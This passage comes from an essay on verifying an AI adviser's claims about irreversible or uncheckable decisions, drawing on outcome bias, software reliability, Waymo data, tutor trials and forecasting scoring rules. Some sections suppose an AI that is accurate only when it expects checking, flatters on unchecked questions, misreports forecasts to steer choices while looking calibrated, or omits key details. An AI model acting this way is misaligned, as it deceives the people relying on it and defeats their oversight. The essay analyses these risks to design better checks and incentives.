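The checkable questions should call on the same knowledge and judgement as the uncheckable ones. A good record on ambulance journeys is a reason to believe the model about claim C, the extra travel time, but not about claim D, whether the merger will cost lives in other departments. Likewise, a good record on next month's waiting lists is little evidence that the model can predict waiting lists in ten years. The boards can partly test how far the model's accuracy carries over by asking checkable questions that are less and less like the ones it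 is known to be good at. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 70% before the questions are much like those about a merger, the boards shouldn't rely on the 95% figure when judging its claims about the merger.

A model's incentives should also be similar for questions that can be checked and questions that can't. Developers can reward it for being right when they know the answer, but otherwise they often have to reward it for answers that people like. The model could then learn to give accurate answers about train times and flattering ones about mergers, and even a long record of correct train times would not reveal the flattery.

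Finally, the model shouldn't be able to tell which answers people will check. Suppose it is right 95% of the time when it expects a check and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Its record will show 95% however long it gets, because it includes only checked answers. If the model can't tell, a random sample is enough to estimate its accuracy on all the answers. A board that checks 100 of 1,000 answers at random and finds 90 correct can be fairly confident that between 83% and 94% of all the answers are correct.

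Random checks work when checking takes a lot of work but is possible, because the board could pick any of the answers. They don't work for a question about a future merger, because the board can never check that answer. The board could hide the question among similarly worded ones about past mergers whose results the model hasn't seen. But a capable model may still recognise that nobody knows the result of a merger that hasn't happened.

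## Decisions made once that cannot be undone

If the boards merge their hospitals, they will eventually have one result to judge their adviser by, and they could still split the hospitals up again at great expense. Other decisions cannot be reversed at all. Biologists can build a *gene drive*, a gene that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, and could use one to make wild mosquitoes infertile or unable to carry malaria. If a government releases such mosquitoes on an AI model's advice, it can do so only once, because nobody can catch the mosquitoes again.

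### How much one result can show

Suppose the government's adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. A good adviser's plans succeed 95% of the time and a poor one's 80% of the time. If the release succeeds, the probability that the adviser is good becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

If it fails, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.20

One success is only weak evidence that the adviser is good, because poor advisers usually succeed too. A failure is much stronger evidence, since poor advisers fail four times as often as good ones, but by then the mosquitoes have been released. The government would need 18 successes in a row to be 95% sure that its adviser was good.

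Success is even weaker evidence that an adviser is careful when the worry is a rare disaster. Suppose a careful adviser's plans end in disaster once in 10,000 times and a careless adviser's once in 100. If the adviser is equally likely to be either, one success raises the probability that the adviser is careful from 50% to only about 50.2%.

### Mistaking luck for judgement

People draw much stronger conclusions than this from a single result. *Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome adds nothing to what the person judging already knew about the decision.

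Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

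Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey questioned afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count. Those seven showed the bias as well.

Learning from an outcome is sometimes reasonable. The government was right to lower its opinion of its adviser after a failure, because it didn't know how good the adviser was. But the students already knew everything the physician had known, including the 8% risk, so the man's death gave them no new information about the decision and shouldn't have affected their judgment of it.

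Knowing how the other option would have turned out doesn't remove the bias either. In another of the experiments, a man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. When he gambled, people rated his choice 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the sure $200, people rated his choice 15.1 if told the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if told it would have won.

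Twenty students are a small sample, and each saw both versions of the bypass case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who said it shouldn't also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). The replication covers only one medical scenario, so it doesn't show how large the bias would be for other decisions.

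A government whose first gene drive goes well will probably trust its adviser far more than 54% justifies, and may check the next plan less carefully.

### Counting clean uses

One way to reduce the role of luck is to pool many decisions. How many it takes depends on how rare the failure is. If each use fails with probability p, the chance that n uses in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, after n clean uses:

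(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean uses needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Pooling the outcomes of separate decisions quickly exposes an adviser whose plans fail one time in five, even if the plans concern a merger, a dam and a tax reform. It is nearly useless for detecting rare disasters. The calculation also assumes that the uses are alike, that their failures are independent and that somebody notices each failure.

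The trial itself can also do harm. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 uses will cause three disasters on average. That may be bearable if each disaster is a ruined crop. If the first one could kill everybody, as in Wentworth's argument about failures that nobody survives, the trial is not an option.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Rules for civil airliners commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

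Software is especially hard to vouch for. Engineers can overload a steel beam and see how much it bears, but a program may fail only on one odd combination of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini work out what a clean record is worth to somebody who has no other reason to trust a program. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

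A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they say budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

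Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common ones show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, engineers had found 40 failures by the first check and 130 by the last. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold between those checks, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

A developer's past successes aren't enough to show that its next release will be safe. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, a company that has released ten AI models without a disaster has about a 92% chance of avoiding one with the eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini think such estimates are probably optimistic because the next product may differ from the earlier ones,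 and new AI models do differ from their predecessors.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that the basic message of their earlier work still held. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor could fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for a similar system 20 years earlier. They also denied that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

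### What driverless cars have settled

Driving is different because crashes happen often enough to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

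The company calculated these figures itself, though it used crash reports that federal rules require. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), closely matches them. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS couldn't do the same analysis for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

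A self-driving fleet's results can show how safely it drives, because the cars repeat a similar task all day and can be compared with human drivers. Each crash may be terrible for the people in it, but the company can still change the software or take the cars off the road.

Some events are still too rare:

- *Deaths.* Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes. Even with no deaths at all in 271.3 million miles, the 3/n rule would allow a rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the death rate on American roads as a whole.
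- *Freeway crashes.* The comparison covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven too few freeway miles.
- *Faults that the whole fleet shares.* A bad update could reach every car on the same day. Millions of miles on the old software say little about that risk, because the cars' failures would not be independent.

The mileage also comes from many versions of the software. Splitting it by version would leave too few crashes to judge each one, so the record shows how safe the cars have been on average and is only indirect evidence of how safe the next update will be.

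### Taking the decision in stages

A government can't test gene drives repeatedly, the way cars can be driven for 271 million miles, but it may be able to avoid making the whole decision in one release. It could begin with caged mosquitoes, then try an isolated island, then a region, and the mainland last. It could also start with a gene drive that should die out after a few generations. The hospital boards could combine their cardiology departments first and keep both emergency departments open for a year.

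Each stage gives people a result while they can still stop. It helps to agree beforehand on what would stop the next stage, because people who have spent three years on a project will find reasons to continue. The boards should also check that they can go back. Once the surgeons at one hospital have found jobs elsewhere, reopening their department may be impossible, even if the plan allows for it.

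Releasing in stages works badly for harms that appear only at full scale. For example, a release on an island with no bats that depend on the mosquitoes would not show whether bats on the mainland would be harmed. Mosquitoes could also carry the gene from the island to the mainland before anybody had decided to release it there.

### What waiting is worth

Acting in stages takes time, so someone has to decide whether the information is worth the delay. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this choice for land development in their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. People who leave a wilderness alone now can build on it later, but they can't turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. If people will learn more about the costs and benefits, leaving the land alone has an extra value, which economists call *option value*, because it lets them use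 what they learn.

A two-period example shows how it works. Suppose a gene drive would save 1,000 lives over the next two years. After that, there is a 70% chance that it saves another 6,000 lives and a 30% chance that it costs 8,000, perhaps because a more dangerous mosquito takes over. A two-year study would reveal which. The expected number of lives saved is

release now: 1,000 + 0.7 × 6,000 − 0.3 × 8,000 = 2,800

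wait, then release only if it is safe: 0.7 × 6,000 = 4,200

The government should wait, even though releasing the mosquitoes now would save lives on average. Waiting means not saving the first 1,000 people, but it avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 8,000 = 2,400 lives. If people could recall the mosquitoes before they did any harm, releasing them now would be best and would save an expected 5,200 lives.

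Waiting is useful only if people learn something from it. If the study had only a 40% chance of detecting a real danger, it would save an expected 960 lives, but waiting for it would lose 1,000, so the government should release now. An adviser who recommends more research should therefore say what the research could find and how likely it is to find it.

Someone also has to estimate the numbers. Even with a perfect study, the answer changes if the chance of harm is below 12.5% instead of 30%, and no result will show afterwards which figure was right.

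### When delay can't be undone either

But waiting also has irreversible consequences. During the malaria study, 1,000 people die of the disease. A hospital near bankruptcy may close before a careful trial of the merger ends.

Waymo makes this argument about its cars, citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years until they are much safer, and found that releasing them earlier could prevent more harm. Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If regulators had first demanded proof that the cars cause fewer deaths, many of the avoided crashes would presumably have happened.

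The objection is right that doing nothing also needs a justification. It is strongest for cars because a company can withdraw a disappointing car, which limits the harm from releasing it too early. Releasing a gene drive early brings its benefits sooner but may cause a loss that nobody can stop. The comparison between releasing and waiting then depends on how likely that loss is, which is the figure people know least about.

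### Rehearsals and near misses

Simulation can supply some of the missing repetitions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that takes one input a month could meet their one-in-a-billion standard after about 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Similarly, a government that consults an AI adviser a few times a year could test it on millions of invented cases.

Testing a system on simulated cases requires someone to know the right answer to each one. Butler and Finelli mention that checking answers can take longer than running the program, and for gene drives there may be no answer to check against. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test set-up could be trusted. If a simulated ecosystem leaves out a predator, even ten million runs won't show how that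 predator affects the outcome.

Simulations built from real events are more convincing. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people caused these crashes, so the test doesn't measure mistakes that only a computer would make.

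*Near misses*, events that could have ended in disaster but didn't, are another source of evidence. NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. Near misses are useful because they are much more common than accidents. If one near miss in 100 turns into a disaster, 3,000 uses without a near miss suggest a disaster rate below about 1 in 100,000. The absence of disasters alone would only suggest a rate below about 1 in 1,000. However, people can estimate the fraction of near misses that turn into disasters only for kinds of disaster that have already happened.

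Near misses can also justify stopping before anyone gets hurt. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The injury statistics leave out freeways, so nobody could have spotted this problem from them.

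Organisations that use AI advice could keep similar records of near misses, where an official catches a serious error in a recommendation just before acting on it. If nobody writes these down, the AI will appear to have made no serious errors.

### A written case for opponents to attack

Waymo already has a safety case for its cars, the kind of evidence-based argument that OpenAI hopes AI developers will produce. It describes the car, the methods for testing it and the results, and argues that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The company lists the hazards and sets standards for each before it releases the software. It then uses crash statistics to check whether the safety case was right.

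Watching what happens after a gene drive is released would reveal a mistake too late, so the argument that it is safe has to be sound beforehand. The government could require its AI adviser to write out that argument, stating which species the gene could spread to, what evidence rules out each harm, and which observations would prove the argument wrong.

The chance that the argument itself contains a mistake can matter more than the risk it calculates. Suppose a safety case puts the probability of disaster at 1 in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is badly flawed, in which case the true probability is 1 in 100. The overall probability is

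0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000

That is a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they would emphasize this kind of uncertainty much more if they rewrote their original paper.

The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, which makes them bad at finding flaws. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 partly blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

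A safety case needs reviewers who benefit from finding mistakes. They should have the same evidence as its authors, enough time, and the right to publish their objections. AI models could do part of this work, for instance by debating the case in front of human judges. Using several models helps less than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that are difficult for one version are often difficult for the others.

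Even hostile reviewers can't show that a gene drive is safe. If they find no flaws, either the safety case is sound or it has a flaw that nobody thought of.

### Who makes the choice

When there is no more evidence to gather, somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept. Littlewood and Strigini call this a socio-political question, and object to stretching technical evidence to make it look like an engineering question. The people in malaria regions would gain most from a gene drive and would also live with its side effects. As with the hospitals' waiting lists, an AI model can estimate the benefits and the harms but can't settle how to weigh them.

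That is a reason to leave the final choice to people whom others can question and remove from office. Outcome bias makes it harder to hold them accountable, because voters may punish or reward a minister for luck. Publishing the reasons, probabilities and rejected alternatives before the decision takes effect partly remedies this, because critics can later judge what the minister knew at the time. But if the minister approves whatever the model recommends, requiring the minister's approval adds no oversight.

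In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over whether people should hand decisions to AI. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Axios also cited Dario Amodei's earlier remarks about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping people in charge. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reported Amodei's reply that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI driving a car is different from an AI governing society. Axios stood by its report.

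Amodei's distinction also matters for verification. People can hand over driving and still find out whether that was a mistake, because a fleet makes the same kinds of decisions millions of times and a city can take the cars off its streets. If they hand over the decision to release a gene drive, they get one result and can't take the decision back.

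## Policy advice when the alternative is never tried

A government can usually reverse a policy, unlike the release of a gene drive, but it may never find out whether it should. Suppose a large bank is about to fail. An AI model advises the government to rescue it, the government spends $20 billion, and no other bank fails over the next year. Supporters say the rescue prevented a panic. Opponents say there would have been no panic anyway, so the government wasted the money. Nothing that happened during the year shows which side is right.

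A bad year wouldn't settle the argument either. If three more banks had failed, supporters could have said ten would have failed without the rescue. As Babichenko points out, people can always defend a decision that turned out badly by saying the alternative would have been worse.

Earlier rescues are a poor guide too. Governments tend to rescue the banks whose failure would do the most damage, so a country that rescued a bank was probably in more trouble to begin with than a country that let one fail.

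### What trials and natural experiments recover

When a policy applies to many people or places, a government can introduce it for some and not for others. If the government chooses which ones at random, the two groups differ beforehand only by chance, so the difference in their later results estimates the policy's average effect.

A government that can't afford tablets for every school at once could draw lots to decide which districts get them in 2027 and which in 2029. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 58% in the early districts and from 50% to 54% in the late ones. The late districts show roughly what would have happened without tablets, so the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. Staggering the roll-out adds little cost, because the government was going to deliver the tablets gradually anyway. But the comparison ends in 2029, when every district has tablets, so it can't measure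 the effect of using them for ten years.

Sometimes an existing rule accidentally creates a useful comparison, called a *natural experiment*. If only schools with a pass rate below 40% get tablets, schools at 39% and 41% are nearly alike except that the 39% schools have tablets. Comparing them shows what tablets do for schools near the cutoff, but provides very little evidence about a school at 80%.

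All these methods measure what a policy does in some places while the rest of the country carries on as before. The effect can be different once the policy applies everywhere. Suppose the country's best secondary schools have 10,000 places and award them by exam. In a trial, students with tablets might win many more places, partly by taking them from students without tablets. Giving every student a tablet would not increase the total number of places won, because there would still be only 10,000.

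Some decisions can't be divided up at all. A country has one exchange rate, and it either rescues its largest bank or doesn't.

### Trials of AI tutors in two places

Even a well-run trial may answer a question only for the place where it happened. In 2026, researchers reported randomised trials of AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Both found gains in mathematics, but the estimated gain was more than three times as large in Sierra Leone.

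Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, Google and its partner Fab AI randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Google's AI tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned and led these lessons, and students used the tutor in pairs. Teachers of the other classes received the same training but taught as usual.

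The tutored classes gained 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress at the pace typical of poorer countries. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan beforehand and hired an outside company to write and run the tests.

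Students with higher starting scores benefited more, with the effect growing by 0.195 for each standard deviation above the average. If that relationship also holds for weaker students, those who started about 1.3 standard deviations below the average gained nothing. A minister who wanted to help the students furthest behind could read the same trial as a failure.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested a different tutor over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. In those grades, students who were behind in mathematics spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included practice software without an AI tutor.

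| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Ordinary mathematics lessons | Usual remedial lessons |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| A student at the 50th percentile would move to about | The 60th | The 52nd or 53rd |

The Tennessee gains were about what earlier studies would predict for Khan Academy without any AI. Students hardly used the tutor. Although 96% of them tried it, the typical student sent it messages on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low can't rule out that the tutor helped a little, because students in the chosen grades got the website and the tutor together. Their trial measured the combined effect, but a school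 that already has the website would want to know what the tutor adds.

Low use is a common problem. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of an AI reading platform in primary schools, in which nearly half of the children assigned to use it on their own never did, despite having time set aside. Supervision may matter a great deal. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports a field experiment in India with Khan Academy, which had modest effects in Tennessee.

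The trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee differed in at least five ways, so nobody can tell which difference explains the gap in their results. AI tutors may work better when teachers lead the lessons, or when the alternative is an overstretched school, since Sierra Leone has too few qualified teachers. But the trials also differed in the product, the length and which students took part. An AI model's advice that another country should buy tutors therefore depends on a judgement about which of the two places that country more closely resembles, and that judgement can't be verified from the trials.

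### Predicting the results of experiments

If AI models could predict the results of experiments, a government could consult them about trials it has no time or money to run. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model now long out of date, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

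That is impressive, but a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size. A model whose predictions were exactly three times too large would have a correlation of 1, and a government that relied on it would buy many things that weren't worth the money. Also, survey experiments mostly measure what people say straight after reading something. A model that does well on them might not have predicted that students in Tennessee would ignore their tutor.

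These predictions can be scored because each experiment has a comparison group. A model can also predict what would happen with and without the bank rescue, but only one of those predictions can ever be checked against what happens.

### How an honest record can hide a lie

A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of what will happen if somebody takes a stated action. A decision-maker might ask an adviser for a conditional forecast for each option, choose the option with the best predicted outcome, and later score the adviser on the forecast for that option. This rewards the adviser for steering the choice towards the option that is easiest to predict.

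Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed this out in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2024) repeats in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A government can choose between policy A, which has a 50% chance of success, and policy B, which has a 25% chance. Its adviser knows these probabilities, but the government doesn't. The government scores the adviser by the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. This is another proper scoring rule, and its best possible score is 0.

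| Adviser | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Government chooses | Adviser's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | A | 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 |
| Dishonest | 20% | 25% | B | 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56 |

Lying about A improves the adviser's score because B fails three times out of four, which makes its outcome easier to predict than A's. The adviser would do even better with a policy that was certain to fail, because it could forecast the failure and get a perfect score of 0.

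Checking the adviser's record won't expose the lie. If this happens 1,000 times, the government will choose B every time, and about 250 of the policies will succeed, as the adviser forecast. The adviser will look calibrated, but honest advice would have produced about 500 successes.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if a government always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make honesty the best strategy for a single adviser.

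This can happen without anyone building an AI model to be manipulative. Hudson describes several ways it could arise, such as companies keeping the models that score best, or a model choosing the forecast it expects to score best.

### Decision markets

Having many advisers doesn't automatically solve the problem. In a *decision market*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, traders bet on the result of each option. The decision-maker chooses the option with the best predicted result, and the organisers cancel all bets on the others.

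*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how the last trader in a prediction market can profit by lying. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast.

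If the trader tells the truth, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the trader claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the trader earns points for correcting the solar forecast. With the scoring rule in the example, the trader's expected gain is 2/9 of a point, while the company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

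Even when every trader is honest, forecasts can mislead if the decision makers know something the traders don't. Hanson discusses this problem in *Decision Selection Bias* on Overcoming Bias.

Suppose the failing bank is equally likely to be basically sound or unsound. The chance of a panic is 10% if it is sound and 60% if it is unsound, with or without a rescue. The government inspects the bank's books in private and rescues it only if it is sound. Honest traders who know this will forecast a 10% chance of panic with a rescue and 60% without one. The rescue therefore appears to cut the risk by 50 percentage points, although it has no effect on the risk.

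Hanson recommends letting the market make the decision directly, or having the decision-makers trade on what they know. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of proposals that would otherwise go ahead. A commenter asked whether traders would then have to forecast the random rejections separately, and the bank example suggests they would. If the government randomly refused 5% of its rescues, most of the banks without a rescue would still be rotten, so an accurate forecast for all unrescued banks would fall only from 60% to about 58%. A forecast for the random refusals alone would be 10%, the same as for the rescued banks, which correctly shows that the rescue has no effect.

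### Choosing every option some of the time

In work they began publishing in 2011, Chen and colleagues found a way to reward an adviser for honesty. The government gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides the adviser's score by the chosen option's probability of being picked.

Suppose the government takes the policy with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other policy 10% of the time. When it takes the less likely policy, it multiplies the score by 10. The adviser's expected score is then

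0.9 × (score on the likelier policy ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score on the other policy ÷ 0.1)

The chances cancel, leaving the sum of the two scores, so the adviser can no longer gain by changing which policy is more likely to be chosen. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest adviser now has an expected score of about −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.25. Reporting 20% for policy A lowers it to about −1.48.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which question it will be, they will neglect the rest. They have a reason to prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

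A government that uses a decision market must sometimes do what it believes is wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that every option in such a market needs some chance of selection, including the worst one. The chance can be tiny, but then the adviser's score depends on rare and enormous payments. If an option with a 1 in 1,000 chance is selected, the score is multiplied by 1,000. Random selection may be acceptable for a choice between two school timetables, but it is hard to see how a finance minister could justify to parliament closing the country's largest bank because of a random number.

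The adviser also has to believe that the government will carry out the option it draws, even a terrible one. If the government quietly draws again instead, it removes the incentive.

### Giving the adviser a share

A government can avoid choosing policies at random by asking an adviser only for a recommendation, instead of a forecast for every option. It then pays the adviser a share of whatever benefit follows. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out exactly which payments keep such an adviser honest.

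Suppose the adviser is paid $1 for every $1 million of national income over the next five years. The adviser expects income of $500 billion with a rescue and $490 billion without one. The adviser therefore expects to earn $10,000 more by recommending the rescue, even though nobody will ever observe the $490 billion.

The government can also learn how good the adviser expects the result to be by offering several shares at rising prices. An adviser who buys every share that costs less than $500,000 and refuses the more expensive ones reveals that they expect income to be about $500 billion.

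Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the government can't reliably get much more than this. A payment that keeps the recommendation honest can't also reward the adviser for accurately reporting, say, the chance of a deep recession, because that would again give the adviser a reason to favor policies with predictable outcomes. If there are several advisers, none can be allowed to profit when the policy fails, so they can't bet against it as traders in an ordinary market could.

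The government also has to express everything it cares about as one number. National income, for example, leaves out who lost their savings, and the two hospital boards would have to put a price on waiting times. As Hudson notes, a policy might even change what people value, and then it is unclear which values the payment should be based on.

Paying the adviser a share of national income also doesn't show whether the advice was right. National income depends on wars, harvests and foreign demand, any of which could easily change it by more than $10 billion. The adviser has a good reason to try, but the size of the payment will mostly reflect luck. Developers could use a similar reward to train an AI model, but they would need a great many decisions for the luck to average out.

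### Competition between forecasters

Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters about every option and pay each one the difference between their scores:

A's payment = A's score − B's score

If A steers the government towards a policy that is easy to predict, it becomes easier for B too, and A gains nothing.

The government also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In one version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each policy and then picks the policy that looks best. Suppose B is honest in Othman and Sandholm's example and A tries to mislead the government:

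- **Running down the better policy.** A says that it has a 20% chance of success instead of 50%. The government believes B and chooses it anyway. A's expected payment is −0.92 − (−0.69), or about −0.22 before rounding.
- **Talking up the worse policy.** A says that it has a 90% chance of success instead of 25%. The government chooses it, and A's expected payment is −1.75 − (−0.56) = −1.19.

If both forecasters understate how well the better policy would do, each gets 0, but either could then earn 0.22 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its report, the government chooses the best policy and both forecasts for that policy are honest. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and both forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum payment works.

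Hudson trained models with ordinary scores and with zero-sum scores in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. With ordinary scores, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate about the full set of actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and results kept improving. The training deliberately let models learn from their influence on the decision, so this is a fair test of the incentive but not of how real advisers behave.

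The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If A knows more than B, A can again profit from steering, because A earns most on whichever policy B misjudges most. The trader who talked a company into solar power profited this way. Hudson lists unequal knowledge as a problem for future work. A follow-up, *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 1 December 2026), still states the result for forecasters with the same beliefs.

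Two copies of one AI model would nearly meet that assumption, but they would also share their mistakes. If both wrongly believed that a policy would fail, both would say so and the government would never try it. Each would receive a payment of 0, the same as if they had been right.

The follow-up deals with a different way to mislead, which is to leave something out. A company is deciding whether to replace its software. It values the possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0:

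| Result | Value | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.60 against 7.45. But suppose the adviser accurately reports only the overall chance of failure, 30% for the old software and 25% for the new. If the company assumes that half of the failures will be minor, the new software looks better, at 7.83 against 7.10.

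Hudson and colleagues prove that no reward can reliably make a single adviser include everything that matters and nothing else. With two advisers, the government can ask the first for a short summary and reward the second, at the first one's expense, for adding a detail that changes the decision. This gives the first adviser a reason to mention major failures at the start. Like the zero-sum forecasts, this works only if the second adviser knows what is missing.

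### Comparing a government with its opposition

Voters face a similar problem because they see the results of the government's policies but never the results of what the opposition proposed. Babichenko asks whether voters can still work out, over many decisions, which side is better informed.

In his model, a decision-maker chooses an action in each period and an adviser names the action it would have chosen. One of them knows everything the other knows, and more. An observer sees both choices but sees the result only of the action taken.

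If both sides simply say what they think is best, the observer may never be able to tell. Babichenko gives an example with a safe policy that always yields 2 and a risky one that yields either 3 or 1. The risky policy is worth trying if its chance of yielding 3 is above 50%. Here are two worlds that produce exactly the same record:

| Share of decisions | Government | Opposition | Result observed | Risky policy's chance of yielding 3, world 1 | Same chance, world 2 |
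|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Safe | Safe | 2 | 0% | 40% |
| One third | Safe | Risky | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| One third | Risky | Risky | 3 in 80% of cases, otherwise 1 | 80% | 80% |

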